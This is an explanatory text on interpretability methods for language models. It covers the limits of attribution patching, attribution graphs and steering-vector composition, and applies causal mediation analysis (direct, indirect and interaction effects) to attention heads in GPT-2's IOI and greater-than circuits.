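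Averaging over more prompts doesn't necessarily help, because the errors are partly systematic. In a GPT-2 example from *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), four components accounted for 80% of the error, and components tended to be wrong in the same direction across prompts. The paper therefore measures the error exactly on some prompts and uses it to correct average effects on others. This cut the error by 75% to 79% on factual completion in two Qwen models, but raised it by 52% on IOI in one of them.

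Attribution patching is also unreliable where the gradient is close to zero. As *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains, the score is then small however much the activation matters. A neuron just below its threshold is an example, because a tiny change has no effect and a full patch may have a large one. Integrated gradients addresses this by replacing the single gradient with an average:

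effect of i ≈ δi · (average of gi between ai and ai + δi)

Averaging the gradient over enough steps along a path that moves only component i, then multiplying by the change in i, gives the exact effect of patching i alone. It doesn't give the effect of patching several components together, which includes their interactions. Another version moves all the components along the path together. Its scores sum to the joint effect because the method divides the interactions among the components. If the output is x × y and both inputs go from 0 to 1, each input gets a score of 0.5. The output 0.5x + 0.5y, which has no interaction, gives the same two scores.

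### Keeping the components with the highest scores

Researchers often build a circuit by scoring components separately and keeping the top k, or all those above a threshold. This works if the effect of a set S is the sum of its members' effects:

effect(S) = sum of effect(i) over every i in S

If effects add, the k highest-scoring components form the best circuit of that size, but this is not necessarily true if components interact. Suppose the model has the earlier pair of redundant heads, A and B, worth 3 points if either is intact, and a head C that always adds 1. Noising one head at a time lowers the model's score by 0 for A or B and by 1 for C, so C appears to be the best single head. But keeping only C preserves 1 of the 4 points, while keeping only A would preserve 3.

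Denoising gives A, B and C scores of 3, 3 and 1. The two highest-scoring heads, A and B, together preserve 3 points, while A and C would preserve all 4. So switching from noising to denoising finds the redundant heads but selects both when one is enough. Redundancy in real models is usually partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup components compensated for about 70% of what a removed component had contributed. A single knockout would then show only about 30% of the contribution, which may be too little for the component to be selected.

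Better estimates of single effects don't solve this problem. Zhang and Wang report that their curvature correction recovered all of the top 20 heads on IOI in GPT-2 small, while attribution patching recovered 95%. But they defined the top heads by exact patching of one head at a time, so a redundant head could be missing from both the exact and the estimated lists. Zhang and colleagues state that accurate single effects don't imply a faithful joint circuit.

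The way to test a circuit is to intervene on many components at once. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define faithfulness as

faithfulness = (score of circuit − score with everything ablated) / (score of full model − score with everything ablated)

They measure faithfulness for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections. In the example with three heads, the circuit containing only C has a faithfulness of 0.25. A low value means that the selection has failed.

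### Attribution graphs

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic introduced a more detailed additive method. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a *transcoder*, a substitute for the MLP layers built from features that are mostly inactive and often easy to interpret. For a given prompt, they freeze the attention patterns and normalisation scales at their measured values and add correction terms so that the substitute reproduces the model's activations exactly. Within this *local replacement model*, the input to a feature t is a sum over earlier nodes s:

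input to t = sum of (activation of s × weight from s to t)

An *attribution graph* draws each term in the sum as an arrow between nodes, which include features, the prompt's tokens and the correction terms. The sum is exact on that prompt, although a feature still becomes active only if its input exceeds a threshold.

The equation can fail when someone changes a feature, because the original model would recompute its attention patterns and normalisation. Ameisen and colleagues tested how much this matters in an 18-layer model. Influence in the graph predicted the effect that ablating one feature had on another, with a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same changes in the replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies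 grew over further layers, especially in the size of the effects, which they suspect is due to the missing normalisation.

*DifFRACT* (2026), which builds attribution graphs for an image generator, found that the graph captured the strongest effects well. Among weaker pairs of features, pairs with similar predicted effects could have actual effects that differed by a factor of ten or more.

Freezing attention can also remove the most interesting part of a computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows information moving from the first "Sally" to the answer, but not why the model attended to that word. Ameisen and colleagues report that this omission made their graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts.

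Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this by modelling the interaction. They divide an attention score into terms for every pair of a query-side feature i and a key-side feature j:

attention score = sum of (activation of i × activation of j × weight of the pair)

Each term is a two-way interaction because it is zero unless both features are active. In the example, features for the names of aunts and uncles on "Sally" helped draw the model's attention to it. When the team removed these features from the key side of the relevant heads, the model predicted generic aunt names instead.

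The experiment also revealed an interaction between heads. The team had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads, but needed fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of the rest. They suspect that other heads normally compensate, and a graph with frozen attention patterns can't show that compensation.

### Adding steering vectors

A *steering vector* is a direction that researchers add to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour, for example to make it answer in German. They often calculate it by subtracting the model's average activation on one type of prompt from its average on another. To combine two behaviours, they can add both vectors, v1 and v2, at strengths α1 and α2. The hope is that

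effect(α1·v1 + α2·v2) = effect(α1·v1) + effect(α2·v2)

Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, describe a 2024 study that largely failed to combine several vectors into one, and a 2025 study that successfully combined two instructions by adding their vectors at different layers. They therefore tested four Llama and Qwen models with each vector added at the layer where it worked best alone. Language vectors worked best in earlier layers and conciseness vectors in middle ones. Combining two vectors this way could produce both behaviours, and combining three was partly successful. Pairs became less reliable as their vectors became more similar in direction, as the language and conciseness vectors did in later layers.

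Even in a perfectly linear model, steering vectors interfere with each other unless they are orthogonal. If two vectors of length 1 have a cosine similarity of c, adding the second changes the stream's component along the first by c. *ORBIT* (2026) reports similarities of −0.45 between the vectors for a concise and an expert tone, and 0.46 between those for a casual and an empathetic tone. At equal strengths, the expert vector would cancel almost half of the concise one. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to subtract the shared direction from the second vector before adding it.

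This overlap isn't an interaction, because each vector could have the same effect on both behaviours whether or not the other is present. To find an interaction, researchers need to measure each behaviour in all four cells of a two-by-two experiment. Kang and colleagues' main score is a harmonic mean of success on each behaviour and the relevance of the answer. It drops sharply if any of these fails, so a high score shows that both behaviours still appear when the vectors are combined. But the score might still be high if the conciseness vector shortened answers less in German than in English.

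*First-Order Steering* (2026) reports that the vectors it derives from changes to a model's weights combine accurately by addition. So vectors don't always interfere with each other, but a result for one set of vectors, layers and strengths may not hold for another.

### The case for additive methods

The main argument for additive methods is that they take less compute. Attribution patching needs only one backward pass per prompt. Zhang and Wang put the compute for integrated gradients over all heads of a model with 8 billion parameters at about 25 GPU-days per task. Exact patching of every pair of components would take far more on a model of that size.

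The approximation is also good for small changes. If a researcher halves the size of a patch, the estimated effect halves but the leading error falls to a quarter. The interaction between two components also falls to a quarter if the researcher halves both patches. Many real interventions aren't small, though. In the video model that *READ* studied, a typical block changed the stream by 24% of its length, and the first block changed it by 97%.

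Rankings can be useful even when the estimated effect sizes are poor. On factual recall in Gemma-2-2B, attribution patching had an error of 52% on the top five components, but its overall ranking still had a correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.72 with the exact ranking. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend approximations of this kind for speeding up searches in large models.

Zhang and Wang suggest using attribution patching as a first screen, then correcting the estimates that look unreliable. They flag a component if its curvature is large relative to its estimated effect. On IOI in GPT-2 small, correcting only the flagged heads achieved 97% of the improvement from correcting every head, with 28% of the computation. This procedure still can't find a head whose backup hides its effect.

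Additive scores still do well on joint tests. Attribution methods were one of the two best-performing types on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, which evaluates whole circuits. The other type optimises a mask that selects which components to keep, so it can account for how they work together.

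## Direct, indirect and interaction effects in activation patching

Noising and denoising can give the same attention head very different scores. *Causal mediation analysis*, a branch of statistics that divides a treatment's effect among the routes by which it acts, shows that the two scores differ by exactly the interaction between the head and the rest of the model's computation.

Giving up smoking lowers the risk of a heart attack, and part of this effect may come from lower blood pressure. In that case blood pressure is a *mediator*, a variable that carries part of the treatment's effect to the outcome. In 1992 James Robins and Sander Greenland formalised the question of how much of such an effect bypasses the mediator. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) recounts that they imagined people stopping smoking while their blood pressure stayed at the level it would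 have had if they had continued. The resulting change in risk is the *pure direct effect*.

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) kept the definition, renamed it the natural direct effect and added a matching indirect effect. In its example, a drug causes headaches, and patients treat them with aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. The indirect effect is how much patients' condition would change if they went without the drug but took as much aspirin as they would have taken with it.

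Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied these ideas to language models. The prompt is the treatment, a head or neuron is the mediator, and the model's output is the outcome. The framework is now so common that Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, use it to organise a survey of the field. Their formula for an indirect effect compares a normal run with the same run after a patch and has no interaction term.

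### Four runs of the model

Let a be the clean prompt and a' the corrupted one, and let M(a) and M(a') be the component's activations on them. Y(a, M(a')) is the score when the model runs on the clean prompt with the component's activation from the corrupted prompt patched in. Combining either prompt with either activation gives four possible runs.

| | Component clean | Component corrupted |
|---|---|---|
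| Rest of the run clean | Y(a, M(a)), the clean run | Y(a, M(a')), noising |
| Rest of the run corrupted | Y(a', M(a)), denoising | Y(a', M(a')), the corrupted run |

The "rest of the run" is everything that the component does not influence, such as the earlier layers and the other heads in its own layer. Later layers recompute in every run. Four effects follow from these scores:

- Total effect: TE = Y(a, M(a)) − Y(a', M(a'))
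- Natural indirect effect: NIE = Y(a, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a'))
- Pure indirect effect: PIE = Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a', M(a'))
- Pure direct effect: PDE = Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a', M(a'))

The NIE is the loss from noising the component, and the PIE is the gain from denoising it. The PDE is how much the clean prompt raises the score when the component keeps its corrupted value. In 2013 the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele gave the name *mediated interaction* to the difference between the two indirect effects:

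INT = NIE − PIE

In terms of the four runs, INT is the combined score of the clean and corrupted runs minus the combined score of the two patched runs. Rearranged, NIE = PIE + INT. The noising run also splits the total effect in two, because Y(a, M(a')) cancels when the NIE and the PDE are added:

TE = NIE + PDE = PIE + PDE + INT

INT is the two-by-two interaction I between the component and its context, which is everything else that the change of prompt affects. In the earlier examples, both factors were components. The NIE is the component's simple effect in a clean context, the PIE is its simple effect in a corrupted context, and the component's main effect is the average of the two.

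*Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example by Pearl and Dana Mackenzie in which the effect is all interaction. A drug activates a protein, and the two work against the disease only in combination. If recovery scores 1, the run with both the drug and the active protein scores 1 and the other three score 0. The PIE and PDE are both 0, while TE, INT and NIE are all 1. Noising would attribute all of the recovery to the protein, and denoising would attribute none of it.

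### Two meanings of "natural indirect effect"

Pearl defines the natural indirect effect with the treatment held at its reference level, which VanderWeele calls the *pure* indirect effect, whereas VanderWeele's natural indirect effect is defined with the treatment held at its active level. In the drug example, Pearl's is 0 and VanderWeele's is 1. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* avoids the ambiguity by calling the two effects "pure natural" and "total natural" indirect effects, respectively. Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow VanderWeele because noising is the more common method in interpretability.

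Pearl proved that the total effect of a change equals its direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change. In a linear model, reversing a change only flips the sign of its effect, so the direct and indirect effects of the same change add up to the total effect, but in other models they may not.

The names also depend on which prompt counts as the treatment. Swapping a and a' turns the NIE into the PIE with its sign reversed, and vice versa. Vig and colleagues start with a sentence such as "The nurse said that" and use an edited sentence, "The man said that", as the treatment. They patch activations from the edited sentence into the original, which gives a natural indirect effect in Pearl's terms and a PIE in VanderWeele's. A researcher who called the original sentence the clean prompt would call the same patch noising. INT has the same value and sign under either labelling.

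### Head 9.9 and three others

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all four runs for every head of GPT-2 small, using the same 1,000 IOI prompt pairs as in their circuit ablations. The table gives the average effects on the logit difference for four heads, and their ranks among all 144.

| Head | Group | PIE | INT | NIE | Rank by PIE | Rank by NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name Mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
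| 9.6 | Name Mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 11.2 | Backup Name Mover | −0.361 | 0.002 | −0.359 | 142 | 141 |

Restoring head 9.9 in a corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than restoring any other head does. Corrupting it in a clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.294. The 95% confidence intervals are ±0.073 and ±0.037, so sampling error can't explain the gap. Head 9.9's main effect, the average of these two effects, is about 1.43.

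Denoising and noising give effects of opposite sign for head 9.6, a Name Mover. Restoring its clean activation in a corrupted run raises the score, but so does corrupting it in a clean run. A researcher who used only noising would conclude that it was one of the three most harmful heads in the model. Head 5.5 shows the opposite dependence on context, with almost no effect in a corrupted run and a large one in a clean run. Head 11.2 lowers the score by about the same amount in both.

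INT measures how much a head's effect depends on the rest of the run, but not why. A negative INT could have several causes. When head 9.9's clean output is patched into a corrupted run, it may be the only strong signal for "Mary", whereas in a clean run other heads also write "Mary", and later heads can compensate when 9.9's output is corrupted. Layer normalisation could also reduce the effect of one more contribution in the same direction.

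For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the PIE also varied so much across prompt pairs that its standard deviation was larger than its average.

Researchers can't calculate a PIE or an INT from mean ablation, because no prompt produces the average activation. Epidemiologists have a way to include fixed values of this kind. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, describe a four-way division of the total effect, which splits the PDE into two parts. One is a *controlled direct effect*, the effect of the treatment with the mediator fixed at a chosen level m:

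controlled direct effect = Y(a, m) − Y(a', m)

The other part, the *reference interaction*, is the rest of the PDE. A researcher could measure both parts by setting a head's output to zero on the clean and corrupted prompts. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* notes that the reference interaction is zero if m is the mediator's own reference value, here M(a'). Ordinary activation patching uses that value, so it needs only PIE, PDE and INT.

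### A route around every component

Information can always bypass a component of a transformer. After an attention head writes to the residual stream, the stream is the sum of the head's output and a *bypass*, made up of the incoming stream and the outputs of the layer's other heads. An MLP layer's bypass is the stream it reads. A change of prompt that alters a component's input therefore also alters its bypass, and later layers respond to the sum of the bypass and the component's output.

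In mediation analysis, the incoming stream is a *recanting witness*, a variable on both the path of interest and another path. To isolate the path through a head, the stream would have to carry clean information into the head and corrupted information around it. *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (2012) explains that the witness is so named because it acts as if the treatment were active for one path, then "changes the story" for the other.

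This is a serious obstacle for epidemiologists. According to *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018), Avin, Shpitser and Pearl proved in 2005 that, under standard assumptions, data identify the effect along a chosen set of paths only if there is no recanting witness. When there is one, two causal models can predict the same result for every ordinary experiment but imply different effects along the chosen paths. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) describes such effects as generally impossible to estimate without stronger assumptions.

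Even with a simple mediator and no recanting witness, natural effects are difficult to measure in people. To find out how much aspirin an untreated patient would take under treatment, a doctor has to treat the patient, and the patient can then no longer be observed as untreated. Pearl credits Robins and Greenland with this point. Randomising patients to two groups doesn't solve the problem, because the definition requires the same person under both conditions.

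Because a neural network can run on both the clean and the corrupted prompt, denoising can give the head its clean value while the paths around it keep their corrupted values. No experiment on a patient can produce this combination. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that denoising measures exactly the effect along the path through the component. Noising leaves the paths around the component clean, so its result also includes the interaction between those paths and the path through the component.

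Naimi (2014) reviewed three objections to natural effects in epidemiology: the effects combine outcomes from incompatible conditions, no experiment can establish them without further assumptions, and their interpretation is ambiguous. Running the model four times answers the second objection and weakens the first, but the third still applies. Patching a head's clean output into a corrupted run may create a state that the model never reaches on any real prompt, so the head's score may reveal little about ordinary behaviour.

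### Interaction as curvature

INT depends on how far the component moves, how far its bypass moves, and how nonlinear the later layers are. Let Ψ(z) be the score as a function of the stream z just after the component writes to it. Let z' be the stream in the corrupted run, δM the change in the component's output between the corrupted and clean prompts, and δB the change in the bypass. Now let the two changes happen gradually, with s and t running from 0 to 1:

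g(s, t) = Ψ(z' + s·δM + t·δB)

The corrupted run is g(0, 0), denoising is g(1, 0), noising is g(0, 1) and the clean run is g(1, 1). The NIE is therefore g(1, 1) − g(0, 1), and the PIE is g(1, 0) − g(0, 0). Each is the total of the slope of g along s, with t fixed at 1 for the NIE and at 0 for the PIE. The difference between the two slopes is in turn the total of the second derivative along t. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use these two steps to obtain

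INT = δMᵀ · H̄ · δB

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, and H̄ is its average over the parallelogram whose corners are the streams in the four runs.

We can check the formula with one coordinate. Suppose Ψ(z) = z², z' = 0, δM = 3 and δB = 4. The four runs give 49, 16, 9 and 0, so the NIE is 49 − 16 = 33, the PIE is 9 − 0 = 9 and INT is 33 − 9 = 24. The second derivative of z² is 2 everywhere, so the formula also gives 3 × 2 × 4 = 24.

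INT therefore can't exceed the length of δM times the length of δB times the greatest curvature within the parallelogram. INT is zero if changing the prompt leaves either the component or its bypass unchanged. It is also zero if the effects of changing the two add throughout the parallelogram, as they do when the later computation is *affine* (linear plus a constant). Neither condition is necessary, because positive and negative curvature can cancel in the average. An INT of zero therefore doesn't prove that the later layers are linear.

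The formula requires Ψ to have continuous second derivatives. Layer normalisation, softmax and GPT-2's smooth activation function satisfy this. A network with hard thresholds doesn't, but the conditions for a zero INT still apply to it.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the result on six heads of the IOI circuit by moving each head's patched activation gradually from its clean value to its corrupted one. INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved. The formula predicts this if the average curvature stays about the same, because the patch changes the length of δM while δB stays fixed.

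Interactions are much rarer in *Tracr* models, which are transformers that a compiler builds from short, human-written programs. Researchers use these models to test circuit-finding methods because the correct circuit is known. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined all 129 Tracr programs in a public benchmark. In 99 of them, INT was below 10⁻⁵ in magnitude for every mediator and every input pair. In the other 30, INT was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching the mediator changed the output.

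Tracr keeps each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. An interaction can arise only where an operation combines the patched variable with another variable that also changes, as when it compares two counts. A method that assumes effects are additive could therefore find the right circuit in most Tracr models and still fail on GPT-2.

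### How far the two rankings disagree

Researchers often use patching to rank components, so INT matters most when it changes the ranking. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by average NIE and by average PIE on five sets of prompts. They used exact patching, so approximation errors don't affect the rankings. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means an identical order.

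| Task | Difference between the clean and corrupted prompts | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| IOI | The names swap roles | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | The gender cue changes | 0.603 |
| Greater-than (completing "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year) | The last two digits of the first year become 01 | 0.513 |
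| IOI | Three unrelated names replace the originals | 0.509 |

In larger models the correlation fell as low as 0.15 for IOI (GPT-2 medium) and 0.10 for greater-than (GPT-2 XL).

Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the pattern to prompt similarity, since similar prompts make δM and δB small. The two IOI results support this, because only the corruption differs between them. But the greater-than prompts differ only in two digits, and the correlation for them is about as low as for IOI with three new names. Prompts with similar wording therefore don't reliably have similar activations, and the curvature may also vary between tasks.

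A Spearman correlation gives every head equal weight, including those with almost no effect. On IOI with three new names, the head ranked 32nd by PIE had an effect of +0.006 and the head ranked 123rd had −0.008. About 90 of the 144 heads were therefore within 0.01 of zero, and much of the disagreement between the rankings may be about the order of these heads. The rankings also disagree about the top heads. In the table of four heads, head 9.9 drops from 1st to 12th and head 5.5 rises from 19th to 2nd.

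### The no-interaction assumption

Vig and colleagues encountered the question of interactions in their first study of mediation in language models. They measured gender bias as the probability of the less stereotypical continuation divided by that of the more stereotypical one. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. They defined the total effect as the relative change in this ratio, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 93.

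For attention heads, they used longer sentences, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and changed "she" to "he". The direct and indirect effects nearly added up to the total effect, which surprised them because the model is so nonlinear. They then proved that the effects add up if patching a head has the same effect in the original sentence as in the edited one. In the notation used here, this condition is NIE = PIE, or INT = 0.

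Vig and colleagues checked the condition for every head on every sentence. When they plotted one indirect effect against the other, the best-fitting line had a slope of 1.04, an intercept of 0.00 and an R² of 0.78. The two effects agreed well on average, but the 22% of the variance that the line doesn't explain could reflect interactions in particular heads and sentences.

The curvature result offers an explanation, because changing one pronoun should move the activations only a little. Yet Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.603 on gender bias. Their result isn't directly comparable with that of Vig and colleagues, who patched a head's attention weights, not its whole output. Vig and colleagues also compared the sizes of effects on individual sentences, where a few large effects can dominate the fit, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared ranks after averaging.

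Vig and colleagues found that effects were roughly additive across attention heads but not across neurons. The summed effects of patching heads separately were within about 11% of the effect of patching them all together. For neurons in GPT-2 small, the separate effects summed to 4.0, but the joint effect was 112.3. Using a ratio as the outcome may account for much of this gap, because many small percentage increases multiply. A 113-fold increase is 4.7 on a natural-log scale, not far from 4.0.

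### Should researchers remove the interaction?

The argument for removing INT is that a component's score should describe only that component. An NIE of 0.294 for head 9.9 depends on the state of the rest of the model as much as on the head itself. Vaidyanathan and colleagues accept that a truly modular description requires explaining and controlling for interactions, but argue that the available remedies create other problems.

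The simplest remedy is to rank components by PIE, that is, to use denoising alone. This would leave head 5.5 in 19th place with a score of 0.020, although corrupting it in a clean run lowers the logit difference by more than one logit. Head 5.5 helps detect the repeated name, and the corrupted prompt has no repeated name for the other heads in the circuit to process. The PIE also depends on the state of the rest of the model, which is corrupted rather than clean.

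Another remedy is to choose prompts that are more alike. If the names are swapped instead of replaced with new ones, INT becomes small and the two rankings nearly match. But patching then hardly disturbs the detection of repetition, and an NIE ranking would leave all four Induction heads out of the top 26. INT can therefore be small just because the experiment left a mechanism undisturbed.

Ikram and VanderWeele address the same question in medicine, where analysts often regard mediated interaction as a nuisance. They argue that it can correspond to a real biological process. For example, acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer. The inflammation heals if the reflux stops, so it is dangerous only while its cause persists, which makes this a case of mediated interaction. High doses of radiation damage the gonads permanently, and the damage causes infertility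 even after the exposure ends, which is pure mediation. A doctor who knew only that tissue damage mediated the effect would not know whether removing the cause would still help. Both examples are deliberately simplified, and Ikram and VanderWeele expect many real diseases to involve both processes.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues take the same position on networks and treat INT as evidence about a head's role. In the IOI circuit, the sign and size of INT broadly match the groups of heads that Wang and colleagues had identified independently. This circuit is a favourable case because the groups have distinct functions and earlier knockouts of whole groups had already revealed the backup heads. In a circuit whose functions are spread across many components, INT would mix several relationships and be hard to interpret.

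Reporting INT requires no such interpretation, and the extra computation is modest. Noising all 144 heads of GPT-2 small takes 146 runs per prompt pair, including the clean and corrupted runs. Denoising them as well brings the total to 290, enough to calculate the NIE, PIE, PDE and INT of every head. A large INT indicates that the head's score depends on its context, though not which other components are responsible.

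## What interactions between attention heads reveal about their roles

A head's mediated interaction, INT, is the loss from noising it minus the gain from denoising it. Heimersheim and Nanda suggested interpreting this difference in terms of AND and OR. If two components form an AND, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising either one alone restores nothing, so each has a positive INT. If they form an OR, denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising either one alone does not break it, so each has a negative INT. In a transformer, an AND might be a later head that depends on an earlier one, and an OR might be two heads that do the same job in parallel.

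Heimersheim and Nanda derived this from a hypothetical circuit with three components. Measurements on GPT-2 small support part of it, but they also show that heads with the same sign can have very different roles.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

OR structures were a known problem for circuit discovery. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes a toy transformer with two heads whose outputs, x and y, are each 0 or 1. The model computes x OR y as 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. None of the three search methods in the study found both heads.

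Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, proposed a way to find and label such structures. They worked with edges, which carry one component's output to a later component. They also added a third type of gate, the ADDER, whose inputs contribute independently. They ran a circuit search with noising and with denoising, then compared the two lists of edges. To check the labels, they removed one or two edges leading into the same component of GPT-2 small and measured how much the output distribution changed on IOI prompts.

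| Search that finds the edge | Label | Result of removing edges |
|---|---|---|
| Noising only | AND | One edge does about as much damage as two |
| Denoising only | OR | One edge does little damage |
| Both | ADDER | Two edges do much more damage than one |

The labels also fit the functions that Wang and colleagues had found for the heads. AND gates typically joined edges from heads with different functions, while OR gates almost always joined edges from heads with the same function. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), a study of how further training changes circuits, uses the same labelling rules.

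However, the labels depend on where each search stops. If the noising list is much longer than the denoising list, some ADDER edges will appear only in the longer list and look like AND edges. Chen and colleagues therefore give both lists the same number of edges, which is reasonable but doesn't guarantee correct labels. The proportions of the gates also depend partly on the search method. A greedy search found roughly equal numbers of all three, while a method that learns which edges to keep found far more ADDER edges.

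### Cross-interactions

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure the relationship between particular components without sorting it into gates. The *cross-interaction* of components A and B, written xINT, is the loss from noising both minus the two separate losses:

xINT(A, B) = loss(A and B) − NIE(A) − NIE(B)

It is also the amount by which A's NIE changes if B is already noised, and vice versa. The loss from noising a whole set C is the sum of its members' NIEs and all the cross-interactions among them. Since each NIE is PIE + INT, the loss splits into

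loss(C) = sum of PIE + sum of INT + sum of xINT over every pair, triple and larger group in C

Measuring the NIE, PIE and INT of every head is therefore not enough to predict the effect of patching several heads together.

An AND interaction gives a positive INT but a negative xINT, because INT is calculated from scores and xINT from losses. The change of context also differs, since INT compares a clean run with a corrupted one, while xINT keeps the prompt clean and changes one other component.

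The greater-than task, in which GPT-2 small completes a date range with a later year, provides an example with MLP layers. Replacing the output of MLP 1 with its average over corrupted prompts lowers the score by 0.374. Doing the same to MLP 2 lowers it by 0.517, and doing it to both lowers it by 1.107. The cross-interaction is 1.107 − 0.374 − 0.517 = +0.216, so each layer matters more without the other. MLP 2 also has a positive cross-interaction with MLP 3, which suggests that it partly duplicates the work of MLPs 1 and 3. MLP 0 has negative cross-interactions with MLPs 1, 2 and 3, between −0.29 and −0.39. An earlier study had described these four layers mostly as a chain, in which each layer relies on those before it. A pure chain would make every cross-interaction negative, because replacing one layer's output would make the next layer less useful.

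### Three patterns in the IOI circuit

The IOI circuit is a good test of whether INT reveals a head's role, because Wang and colleagues had already assigned the roles by other means. Vaidyanathan and colleagues calculated the averages below from 1,000 prompt pairs in which the corrupted prompt has three new names.

| Group | PIE | INT | NIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name Mover | 0.82 to 2.58 | −2.28 to −0.44 | −0.47 to 0.38 |
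| Backup Name Mover | −0.36 to 0.48 | −0.37 to 0.18 | −0.36 to 0.34 |
| S-Inhibition | −0.02 to 0.25 | 0.38 to 1.24 | 0.51 to 1.21 |
| Induction | 0.00 to 0.02 | 0.11 to 1.06 | 0.11 to 1.08 |
| Duplicate Token | −0.14 to 0.00 | 0.18 to 0.54 | 0.17 to 0.54 |
| Previous Token | −0.01 to 0.00 | 0.07 to 0.45 | 0.06 to 0.45 |
| Negative Name Mover | −1.61 to −0.85 | 0.02 to 0.37 | −1.25 to −0.83 |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the first pattern *backup compensation*. In this pattern, a head has a negative INT, so it contributes less when the rest of the run is clean. All three Name Movers and five of the eight Backup Name Movers behave this way.

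*Context-specific* heads have a PIE near zero and a positive INT. Restoring one of them in a corrupted run has almost no effect, but corrupting it in a clean run harms performance. The Duplicate Token, Induction, Previous Token and S-Inhibition heads fit this description, though some S-Inhibition heads have a slightly larger PIE.

*Harmful* heads have a negative PIE and a positive INT. These are the two Negative Name Movers, which lower the logit difference in both contexts, but by less in a clean run. Head 11.10's effect differs by only 0.02 logits between the contexts.

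The signs alone would not reproduce this grouping, because Duplicate Token head 0.1 has a PIE of −0.14 and an INT of +0.32, the same signs as the Negative Name Movers, yet it helps the model in a clean run. Someone analysing an unfamiliar circuit would have to decide how close to zero a PIE must be before its sign can be ignored.

### What each ranking leaves out

Wang and colleagues found that only four of the eight backup heads behave much like Name Movers: 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10. Among all 144 heads, these four rank between 4th and 12th by PIE. By NIE, head 9.0 falls to 128th, but the other three rank between 15th and 26th, which keeps them within the size of the published circuit, 26 heads.

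A larger problem with PIE is that it leaves eight of the nine Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token heads out of the top 26. It ranks the ninth, Induction head 5.5, 19th. NIE ranks all nine in the top 26. These heads all depend on a repeated name, which the corrupted prompt lacks.

The top 26 heads by NIE include 19 from the published circuit, and the top 26 by PIE include 14. Neither top 26 includes the Negative Name Movers, because both rankings run from most helpful to most harmful. Ranking by the absolute size of the effect would include them, along with Name Mover 9.6, whose NIE is −0.47, but not head 9.0, whose NIE is only −0.02.

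### The S-Inhibition heads and their inputs

The S-Inhibition heads use information about the repeated name from the nine earlier heads. If the two groups work in series, ablating a head in one group should make each head in the other matter less. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested all 36 pairs between the groups. Every interaction was negative, ranging from −0.004 to −0.503, and every 95% confidence interval excluded zero.

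The largest interaction was between S-Inhibition head 8.6 and Induction head 5.5. Corrupting head 5.5 normally causes a drop of 1.08 logits, but the drop is only 0.58 if head 8.6 is already corrupted. This partly fits the AND structure that Heimersheim and Nanda described, but only partly because three other S-Inhibition heads can still use head 5.5's output.

### Backups that do not back up

If a backup head takes over from the Name Movers, its NIE should rise when they are ablated. The table shows the effect of ablating all three Name Movers, based on Vaidyanathan and colleagues' figures.

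| Backup head | NIE, Name Movers intact | NIE, Name Movers ablated | Change (xINT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | 0.113 | 0.098 | −0.015 |
| 10.1 | 0.110 | 0.127 | +0.017 |
| 9.0 | −0.024 | −0.015 | +0.009 |
| 10.6 | 0.177 | 0.274 | +0.097 |
| 9.7 | 0.336 | 0.364 | +0.028 |
| 11.9 | 0.045 | 0.111 | +0.066 |
| 10.2 | 0.052 | 0.312 | +0.260 |
| 11.2 | −0.359 | 0.237 | +0.596 |

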